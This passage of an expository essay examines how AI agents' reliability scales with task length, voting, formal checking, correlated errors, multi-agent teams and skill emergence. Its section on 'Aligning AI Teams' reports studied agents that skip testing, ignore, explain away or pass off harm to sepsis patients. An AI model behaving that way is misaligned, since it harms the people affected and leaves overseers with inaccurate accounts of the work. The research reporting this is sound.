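Human success rates didn't fit the model. People succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which understates the contrast.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that the data combine people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern.

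Combining tasks of different difficulty has this effect too. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It succeeds on about 36% of 8-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, doubling their length would square the success rate, giving only 13%. The hourly failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task. METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

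In 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success curves alone can't support that conclusion, since a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising failure rates can produce the same curve. Repeated runs help to separate the possibilities. If a task has a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the chance that two runs of length $t$ both succeed is

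$$e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-2\lambda t},$$

which is the chance that one run of length $2t$ succeeds. This remains true after averaging over tasks with different values of $\lambda$, provided that long and short tasks have the same mixture. A rising failure rate makes two successes on the same task more common than this, and a falling rate makes them rarer.

Zhao found no evidence of falling failure rates in METR's data. In the older dataset, the rates appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models. In the newer one, they appeared to rise for three of the five strongest models that Zhao could test in the same way, but that evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The reading also requires that the first hour of a ten-hour task be as hard as a one-hour task, and METR's data can't generally show whether it is.

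### The same steps in a longer task

To check that assumption directly, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model had to multiply its current result by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that shared the same first 24 steps. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

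So success at a step is not necessarily preserved when the task gets longer. In a second experiment, among runs that reached step 19, the model failed between steps 19 and 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task had 24 steps and in 13.4% when it had 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens. The success rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell further, by 31.5 percentage points, when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. The longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

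Performance also got worse as the long tasks went on. In the first experiment, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant failure rate would imply. But when Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, failure rates returned to those of a short task. This may be because the lists were shorter again, or because the model's earlier reasoning was gone.

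Zhao also tested a version in which no step used the result of an earlier one. Accuracy on the first 24 answers still fell by 3.6 percentage points when the list of problems was longer. So a model's errors may not be independent even when the steps of its task are. Both models are modest by current standards and the tasks are artificial, so the effects may differ in size for the best agents. METR's tasks are also further from the textbook case, because METR excludes work that is easy to split up. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

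### Errors that spread and errors that get fixed

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so the models could fail only in carrying out the steps. Models were more likely to make mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

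In the $p^n$ model, such spreading makes no difference to the final score, because the first error has already ruined the task. It matters when a test gives partial credit, or when the model can still repair the damage. Suppose a model notices and fixes a share $r$ of its errors straight away. Its effective success rate per step becomes

$$1-(1-p)(1-r).$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.9$, this is 0.999, so the model can go 693 steps, rather than 69, before its chance of success falls to half. Longer horizons may thus come from better repair as well as from fewer mistakes, and a curve of finished tasks doesn't show how much each contributed.

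If errors stay repairable for longer, the chance of success need not shrink towards zero as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent is developing a program. At each step, a working program has a 1% chance of breaking, and a broken one has a 10% chance of being fixed. Over many steps, the chance that the program works levels off at $0.10/(0.01+0.10)$, or about 91%. If earlier errors confuse the agent and cut its chance of a repair to 1%, the figure drops to 50%. Real projects also carry a risk of irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and that risk still accumulates with each step.

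### What the account assumes about the parts

The product formula doesn't need independence if one uses the right success rates. The chance of getting every step right is always

$$P(1)\,P(2 \mid 1)\,P(3 \mid 1,2)\cdots P(n \mid 1,\dots,n-1),$$

where each factor is the chance of getting a step right, given that all the earlier ones were right. This equation is exact, but it requires success rates measured inside the whole task. Zhao's experiment shows that rates from a shorter task can be too high.

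If we know only that the $n$ steps of a task succeed with average probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with a probability between $\max(0, 1-n(1-p))$ and $p$. It is lowest when the errors fall in different runs as far as possible, and highest when they all fall in the same runs. For ten steps at 90%, the range is 0 to 90%, so we need to know how the errors depend on each other. At 99%, the range is only 90% to 99%, so the dependence hardly matters.

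The account therefore assumes an average success rate for each step and some knowledge of how errors are correlated, but no guarantee that any particular step will succeed. Either developers must make errors rare enough for the length of the task, or the system needs a way to catch them, such as voting or checking.

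## How unreliable parts can make a reliable whole

Early computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could misfire. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) worked out how to build a reliable machine from such parts. The text began as five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and was published in 1956.

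Small errors gradually destroy information. Suppose a memory element copies a stored bit, a yes or a no, at every step, and flips it by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. If the bit was right at the start, then after $s$ steps it is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\varepsilon)^s.$$

If each step has a 1% chance of flipping a stored bit, the chance that the bit is still correct falls to 57% after 100 steps, which is little better than guessing. Gács (1986) concludes that a machine with faulty parts has to actively maintain its stored information.

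### Copies and majority votes

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and use the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy errs independently with probability $\eta$, at least two are wrong with probability $3\eta^2(1-\eta)+\eta^3 = 3\eta^2-2\eta^3$. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

But the element that takes the vote can misfire too. If it does so with probability $\varepsilon$, the output is wrong with probability

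$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3).$$

A long computation repeats this step at every stage, so its reliability depends on where the error rate settles. Suppose the voting elements misfire 1% of the time and the copies start with an error rate of 20%. Successive votes lower the rate to 11%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%, and it settles just above 1%. If the voting elements instead misfire 20% of the time, even copies that start with an error rate of 5% rise to 20%, 26% and 30%, and approach 50%, where the output carries no information. Voting among three copies can hold the error rate at a level below 50% only if the voting elements misfire less than one time in six.

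A complete machine is harder to protect, because many of its elements combine signals that are supposed to differ, so they can't correct an error by majority vote. Von Neumann's full construction works only if the elements misfire less than 0.73% of the time. Each additional step between input and output also roughly triples the number of elements needed. A computation 160 steps deep would need more elements than there are electrons in the universe, by the estimate von Neumann used.

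Another of von Neumann's designs avoids this explosion by replacing every wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal. A bundle counts as yes if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as no if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra elements push the bundle back towards all on or all off. If elements misfire 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires goes wrong about 3% of the time. With 5,000 wires, it goes wrong about six times in a million, and with 20,000, less than once in $10^{18}$. If elements misfire more than 1.07% of the time, no bundle is large enough to make the operation reliable. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors, which was impractical at the time.

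All of this assumes that errors are independent. The design scrambles the order of the wires in each bundle because wires that share a source would otherwise err together, and the machine could preserve errors instead of correcting them.

With language models, ordinary software can count the votes, and it practically never miscounts. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, repeated voting shrinks any error rate below one half, so components barely better than chance are enough in principle. The idea dates back to von Neumann's lectures. *reliable organization of unreliable* (2012), a post that quotes the history *Turing's Cathedral*, recounts how the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann designed circuits for components with a 51% chance of being right. With a perfect counter, the majority of 10,001 independent voters of that quality would be right about 98% of the time.

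### Voting until one answer leads

Polling thousands of voters on every question is wasteful when most questions are easy. A more efficient rule is to keep asking until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other.

Suppose only two answers ever come up, the right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it must contain $w+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and the other way round. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The original is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$, whatever $w$ is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the total chances of the two outcomes differ by the same factor. They also add up to one, because one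 answer eventually wins. It follows that

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, a model that takes a single vote at each step has practically no chance of getting a million steps right. If the winning answer must lead by $k=3$ votes, the wrong answer wins at about one step in a million, and the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time. With $k=4$, it succeeds about 99% of the time. Each vote added to the required lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success.

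The next table gives the lead needed for a 95% chance of completing a million steps.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.51 | 420 | 21,000 |

Being better than chance is enough, but components close to chance are very expensive to use.

The formula also requires $p$ to be above one half at every step, not just on average. If the right answer gets only 40% of the votes at some step, it wins 23% of the time with $k=3$ and less than 2% of the time with $k=10$. More voting makes that step worse, and one such step is enough to ruin the task. (Assuming a single wrong answer is pessimistic, though. If the other 60% of votes were spread over many different wrong answers, the right one could still win.)

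### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tried this rule on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could solve the puzzle on their own with five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

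Their system, called MAKER, makes a fresh call to a model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call.

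Since no call sees the earlier history, a step in a long puzzle looks much like a step in a short one. In Zhao's experiments, models got worse at the same steps when the task was longer, but Meyerson and colleagues found that error rates per step stayed about the same as they added disks to the puzzle. Success at a single step is a preserved property here because the designers removed the surroundings that might have changed it.

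They chose a model by testing several on a sample of steps. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models. Its errors also seemed independent enough for voting to work, because it got no step wrong twice in two runs over the same 10,000 steps. They calculated that the winning answer needed a lead of three votes. The system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were wrong more often and tended to occur at the same steps.

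In the full run, the system got every move right. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. At that step, sampled answers for the two wrong candidates contain the same mistake: they treat the bottom disk of a peg as its top disk, and so move the wrong disk. The two candidates recorded the resulting position differently, so the system counted their votes separately. If they had matched, their votes would have been combined and the correct answer's lead would have been smaller.

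The run required more than three million model calls. The small model cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models would have, though some of those made fewer errors. In theory, the cost for $s$ steps grows in proportion to $s \ln s$, so doubling the length of the task slightly more than doubles the cost. Asking for $m$ steps in one call raises the cost by a factor of about $1/p^{m-1}$, because votes count as equal only if all $m$ steps match. At $p = 0.99$, the factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

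The puzzle suits the method unusually well because it divides into small steps of nearly equal difficulty, each with one right answer, and the prompt supplies the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve it. They wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, and left open whether voting helps to make one. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to split multiplication problems into smaller ones. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But unlike multiplication problems, most planning problems don't have a single right answer for agents to agree on.

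### One small trusted checker

A checker tests each answer against a standard instead of comparing it with other answers, so one right answer is enough. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 1% of attempts. Voting would almost certainly pick a wrong answer if the wrong attempts mostly agreed. With a perfect checker, 460 independent attempts give a 99% chance of finding at least one correct answer. If the attempts aren't independent, finding one may take longer, but the checker still rejects wrong answers.

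The checker itself has to be extremely reliable, however. If it always accepts right answers and also accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

When $p$ and $f$ are both 1%, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, so a checker that is right 99% of the time can't be relied on when the model is usually wrong. Software tests have this problem because they cover only some possible inputs and can accept a faulty program.

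A mathematical proof can be written in a formal language that lets a program test whether every line follows from earlier lines and the accepted axioms. Proof systems such as Lean use a small core program, called the kernel, for this test. The software that searches for proofs can be large and full of faults, because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

In AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2024, a language model proposes steps of a proof and Lean checks them. After people had translated the problems into Lean, the system proved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

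Nobody could guarantee that the model would propose a correct step. The same arrangement can cover much longer arguments, because large proofs consist of lemmas, smaller results that later steps rely on. If the kernel accepts a proof of every lemma and a proof that the lemmas imply the theorem, the theorem is proved. This is guarantee transfer, as in conventional engineering, except that the guarantees are about the texts the models produce, not the models. It avoids the difficulty of writing contracts for language models, because the kernel's guarantee doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Checking proofs this way can also improve on the work of human experts, who are unreliable parts too, because the kernel rejects proofs with gaps that a human reader might miss.

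A kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers if $n$ is greater than 2. If someone formalising it accidentally added two conditions that can't both hold, the statement would cover no cases and be easy to prove. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't establish anything about Fermat's equation. A person can check the statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is harder to check because it places every such group in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions, all of which must be defined correctly. People must also trust the axioms, the kernel and the computer it runs on, though they can reduce the risk by running another kernel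 written independently.

Most tasks have no formal statement. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a summary good or a business plan sensible, and a committee of models doesn't remove this difficulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, points out that an ensemble of any size still judges a product against a specification it didn't write and can't question.

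### When copies make the same mistakes

Without a perfect checker, much depends on how often voters err together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two voters, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives the variance of the share of wrong votes among $K$ voters with error rate $\epsilon$ as

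$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big].$$

For independent voters, the bracket equals one. Correlated voters are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, namely

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, three voters are worth 1.5 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than two.

The measured number of effective independent voters can be very low. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested votes among three trading signals from language models. The correlation was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal, while independent voters of the same quality would have been right 64.9% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging other models' outputs were equivalent to about 2.2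 independent judges. Their majority accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independence would imply, and no weighting of the votes closed the gap.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in one standard model of correlated errors, adding voters can't push the error rate below a certain floor. If every voter has accuracy $\alpha$, the floor is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

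where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. (Here $\rho$ is the correlation between hidden scores that determine whether each voter errs.) With 90% accuracy and $\rho=0.5$, infinitely many voters would still be wrong 3.5% of the time. These are the questions that are so hard or misleading for all of them that most get the answer wrong.

Combining models from different companies improves reliability only to a limited extent, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. On another collection of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random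 choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this agreement, since good models would then give the same "wrong" answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also found little useful variety among models from 20 providers.

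A test of 15 models on Colombian law shows how voting can fall short of checking. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect checker could have reached that score by picking out the right answers.

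Redundancy still helps sometimes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It cites another in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, by contrast, the best three-judge panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and debate among models gave worse results than the strongest debater alone.

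The success of MAKER is consistent with these results. GPT-4.1 mini could carry out the procedure, and its occasional slips mostly happened at different steps in different runs. Voting removes such slips but not misconceptions that most of the voters share, which seem to be common on hard questions of fact or judgement.

### Dividing work among agents

In many agent systems, the agents do different jobs and pass their results to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares such teams with single agents on six collections of tasks. A 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of task, model and team structure. The teams and single agents had the same tools and equal computing budgets.

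In an "independent" team, the agents work separately, and software joins their outputs without comparing them. In a "centralised" team, one agent distributes the work and checks the results, while the members of a "decentralised" team discuss the task until they agree. The table compares the teams' success rates with those of single agents.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
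|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The changes are relative, so an 81% rise in financial analysis means a change from 35% to 63%. Across all tasks and structures, the average change was −0.3%.

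Financial analysis benefits from multiple agents because they can study a company's filings, news and operations separately and then combine what they find. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps that must be done in order. In one example, the centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages between the agents took up computing budget that a single agent could have used for the task.

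Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, but teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The independent teams didn't vote, so their poor results aren't evidence against majority voting.

The study proposes a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. Five of the six task collections roughly fit this, but on command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19% worse than single agents that succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical model behind the rule explains 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures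 of coordination add little. The strongest AI models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current.

Adding agents can make each one less efficient. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developing web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. Similarity between agents can also be a disadvantage. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that had to divide themselves between two services to complete as many jobs as possible. They had identical prompts and couldn't see each other's choices. When they all chose the same service, each agent's choice was reasonable given what it knew, but the other service stood idle and the group completed fewer jobs than it would have on average by choosing at random with the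 right probabilities.

### Safe agents in less safe teams

Each agent may also do its own job well while none takes responsibility for the overall result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to give up one goal or compromise.

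The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 for two other models. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a test of a single agent nor a test of the same team on another task predicts how a team will behave.

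The model was cautious about patients when it worked alone but largely lost that caution in a team, even though its weights were identical. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this mainly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

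Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that these behaviours caused the gap. The Claude model that identified them from the transcripts already knew each run's outcome, though it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one model. All the agents in the study were Claude models.

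Extra reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system didn't reliably help either. Making one programmer responsible for safety, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. In the most reliable solution, the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The programmer responsible for safety acts somewhat like a checker, but isn't guaranteed to catch every problem.

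The agents in these teams shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had to share something with the others. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a budget for running computing jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Participation also fell as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents took any action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

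Teams also did worse than the coordinator at booking urgent clinic appointments, merging changes to shared software, and arranging group orders and trips. For group orders and trips, the relevant request reached the agent that completed the order or booking in at least 94% of cases. But the agent often acted before reading its messages, so the request was in the text the agent was working from in only 47 to 67% of cases.

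Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a program that blocked checkout until the agent had read them. With Opus 5, this rescued 73% of the cases. Rerunning the same cases without the block rescued 46%, so luck explains much of the recovery, but the block clearly helped. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator didn't get those instructions, so this doesn't show that teams are better, but it does show that the agents could achieve much more than they had.

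### What remains to be guaranteed

Voting can work even if every voter often fails, but the right answer must be more likely than any particular wrong one at each step, and the voters mustn't share too many errors. The first condition is still a kind of guarantee about the components, because it must hold at every step that matters. But it is much weaker than a guarantee of success, and developers can usually only estimate from samples whether it holds. With a checker, nearly all the attempts can fail, and their errors can be correlated, as long as one attempt eventually succeeds. Only the checker then needs a strong guarantee, and it can be small enough for people to inspect.

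Both methods thus replace strong guarantees on every part with requirements that an unreliable model can sometimes meet. They also rely on someone to divide the task sensibly and define success, and the experiments with teams show how much can go wrong when agents have to do this themselves. Neither method explains why a model does better than chance, and even a million votes would not solve the Towers of Hanoi if the model's answers were no better than random guesses.

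## How competence at combinations of skills grows with scale

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use the scaling law to explain the competence that voting and checking depend on. They take the fall in average prediction error as given, without trying to explain how training works, and calculate what it implies for a model's skills, alone and in combination.

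### Texts, skills and misunderstandings

The theory divides language into pieces of text, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Understanding a piece takes $k$ skills, which the theory treats as random draws from a large set. One skill might be working out what a pronoun refers to, and another might be knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. Arora and Goyal connect each text to each of its skills and call the result the skill graph. The theory doesn't require a list of the skills.

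Each text comes with simple multiple-choice questions that test understanding. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on randomly chosen texts that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that need both. When the model fails on a text, the failure counts against every skill the text needs, even if only one skill caused it. This method understates what the model can do, but with it, the theory doesn't have to define how skills combine.

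Arora and Goyal connect competence with prediction error using an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People are certain that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each reading a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, on the question of who feared violence. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, so all of the model's loss is excess loss.

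If misunderstandings show up only in the excess, small improvements in total loss can matter a great deal. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, giving Chinchilla ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would lower its loss only from 1.94 to 1.81 but would halve the excess.

### How unevenly errors can fall

Let $\theta$ be the share of texts that a model fails. A failed text counts against every skill it requires, so the average failure rate across skills, weighted by how often each skill occurs, is also $\theta$. The same is true of pairs and larger groups of skills.

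But a model's competence at individual skills can be far from its average. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, each text needs eight of them, and the model fails 10% of texts. Those could be all the texts that need any of about 130 particular skills, and the model would then have no competence at those skills. Arora and Goyal can't rule this out by assuming that errors are spread evenly, because where a model fails depends on what it has learned, and nobody knows enough about training to predict that.

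They therefore allow the errors to fall anywhere, even where an adversary who knew the whole graph would put them. Choose a share of skills $\alpha$ and a factor $\beta$ greater than 1, with $\alpha\beta<1$. Their main theorem, in a more compact form than theirs, is that if

$$H(\theta) < k\,\theta\, D(\alpha\beta \,\|\, \alpha),$$

then, almost certainly, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the skills have a failure rate of at most $\beta\theta$. Here

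$$H(\theta) = -\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$$

measures how many ways there are to choose the failed texts, and

$$D(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

measures how unlikely it is that a random process with average $b$ produces the share $a$.

The proof compares these two quantities. With $N$ texts, the adversary can choose the failed ones in about $2^{H(\theta)N}$ ways. In any one of these choices, $k\theta N$ lines run from failed texts to randomly drawn skills. A set containing a share $\alpha$ of the skills should receive about a share $\alpha$ of the lines. The probability that it receives $\alpha\beta$ or more is about $2^{-k\theta N D(\alpha\beta\|\alpha)}$. When the condition holds, multiplying the number of choices by this probability gives practically zero, so the random graph almost certainly contains no such arrangement for the adversary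 to pick. (The number of possible sets of skills hardly affects the result, because there are far fewer skills than texts.)

For example, if $k$ is 8 and $\theta$ is 10%, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of no more than 31%. Averaging alone shows that at most a third of skills can exceed 31%, and the theorem lowers that to a fifth. If the model fails only 5% of texts, the limit for the best 80% of skills falls from 31% to 16%. If $\theta$ stays at 10% but each text needs 16 skills, the limit falls to 24%, because failures that involve more skills are harder to concentrate on a few. Arora and Goyal therefore expect complex texts to teach skills more effectively than simple ones at the same loss.

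The theorem doesn't specify which skills make up the 80%. Any particular skill may be among the other 20%, for which the theorem sets no limit on the failure rate, and a model may misapply even a skill it has mostly learned. The result therefore applies to most skills on average, without guaranteeing a model's performance on any particular one.

### From single skills to groups of four

Now suppose developers scale up the model until its excess loss halves, and that the share of failed texts halves too, from 10% to 5%. Arora and Goyal join the texts at random into pairs. A joined text fails if either half fails, so at most 10% of joined texts fail. Each joined text needs 16 skills, which form eight random pairs. Treating every pair as a single skill gives the same numbers as before, with $\theta$ at 10% and $k$ at 8, so at least 80% of pairs have a failure rate of no more than 31%, which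 was the bound for single skills before scaling. If the excess loss halves again, joining the texts in fours gives the same bound for groups of four skills.

The $p^n$ formula gives the same growth rate for task length, but only if errors are independent. Arora and Goyal don't assume anything about where the errors occur.

However, the skills in a group may come from different halves or quarters of a joined text. In that case, the bound applies to understanding several texts in a row, which is easier than using four skills in one sentence.

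With the original constants, each doubling also takes about a hundred times the compute, because halving Chinchilla's excess loss requires ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Arora and Goyal, and more recently *Skill Neologisms* (2026), describe each doubling as the result of a tenfold increase in parameters, but without extra data that increase would cut Chinchilla's excess loss by less than a fifth. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponents are slightly more favourable and imply that increasing both tenfold would divide the excess by about 2.3.

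The corollary matters because there are so many groups. Ten thousand skills form about $4\times10^{14}$ groups of four, while a large training set might have $10^{13}$ tokens. Even if every 100 tokens made up a text with eight skills, and so contained 70 groups of four, the whole training set would contain less than 2% of the groups. A model that is competent at most of them must therefore be handling combinations it has never seen. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model becomes good at single skills after training on $10^{10}$ tokens. A correspondingly larger model trained on $10^{13}$ tokens should be as good at most groups of eight, of which there are about $2.5\times10^{27}$.

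The argument is sensitive to the number of skills, which nobody knows. A thousand skills would form only about $4\times10^{10}$ groups of four, so the same training set could contain each group more than a hundred times.

### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

The scaling law is the best-tested assumption, despite the doubts about its constants and range. But Arora and Goyal acknowledge that it doesn't predict how quickly the loss falls on mathematics or code in particular.

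The theory also assumes that a model's loss on the test questions matches its excess loss to within a factor of about 1.1. Researchers can't check this directly, because measuring excess loss requires knowing how uncertain a perfect predictor would be about every word. Arora and Goyal prove that a suitable question exists at each point in a text, but the question is artificial: it divides all possible next words into two lists and asks which list contains the real one. Their proof also shows only that the error rate is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss. If errors fell no faster than this bound, halving them would require cutting the excess loss to a quarter, which takes two tenfold increases in scale instead of one.

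Indirect evidence on this assumption is mixed. Du and colleagues found that exam scores rose once training loss fell below a threshold, so loss is informative about abilities. But *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which loss did not directly correlate with performance on practical tasks.

Random mixing of skills has had a partial test. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, checked that pairs of language skills occur roughly independently of each other, but larger groups would have taken too much computing. Real texts also have subjects, and a recipe is more likely to need knowledge of ovens than of contract law. Arora and Goyal allow for this to some extent by letting skills differ in frequency and by dividing language into clusters such as news and science. (The quantization model, another theory of scaling, makes the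 opposite simplification that each prediction depends on a single skill.)

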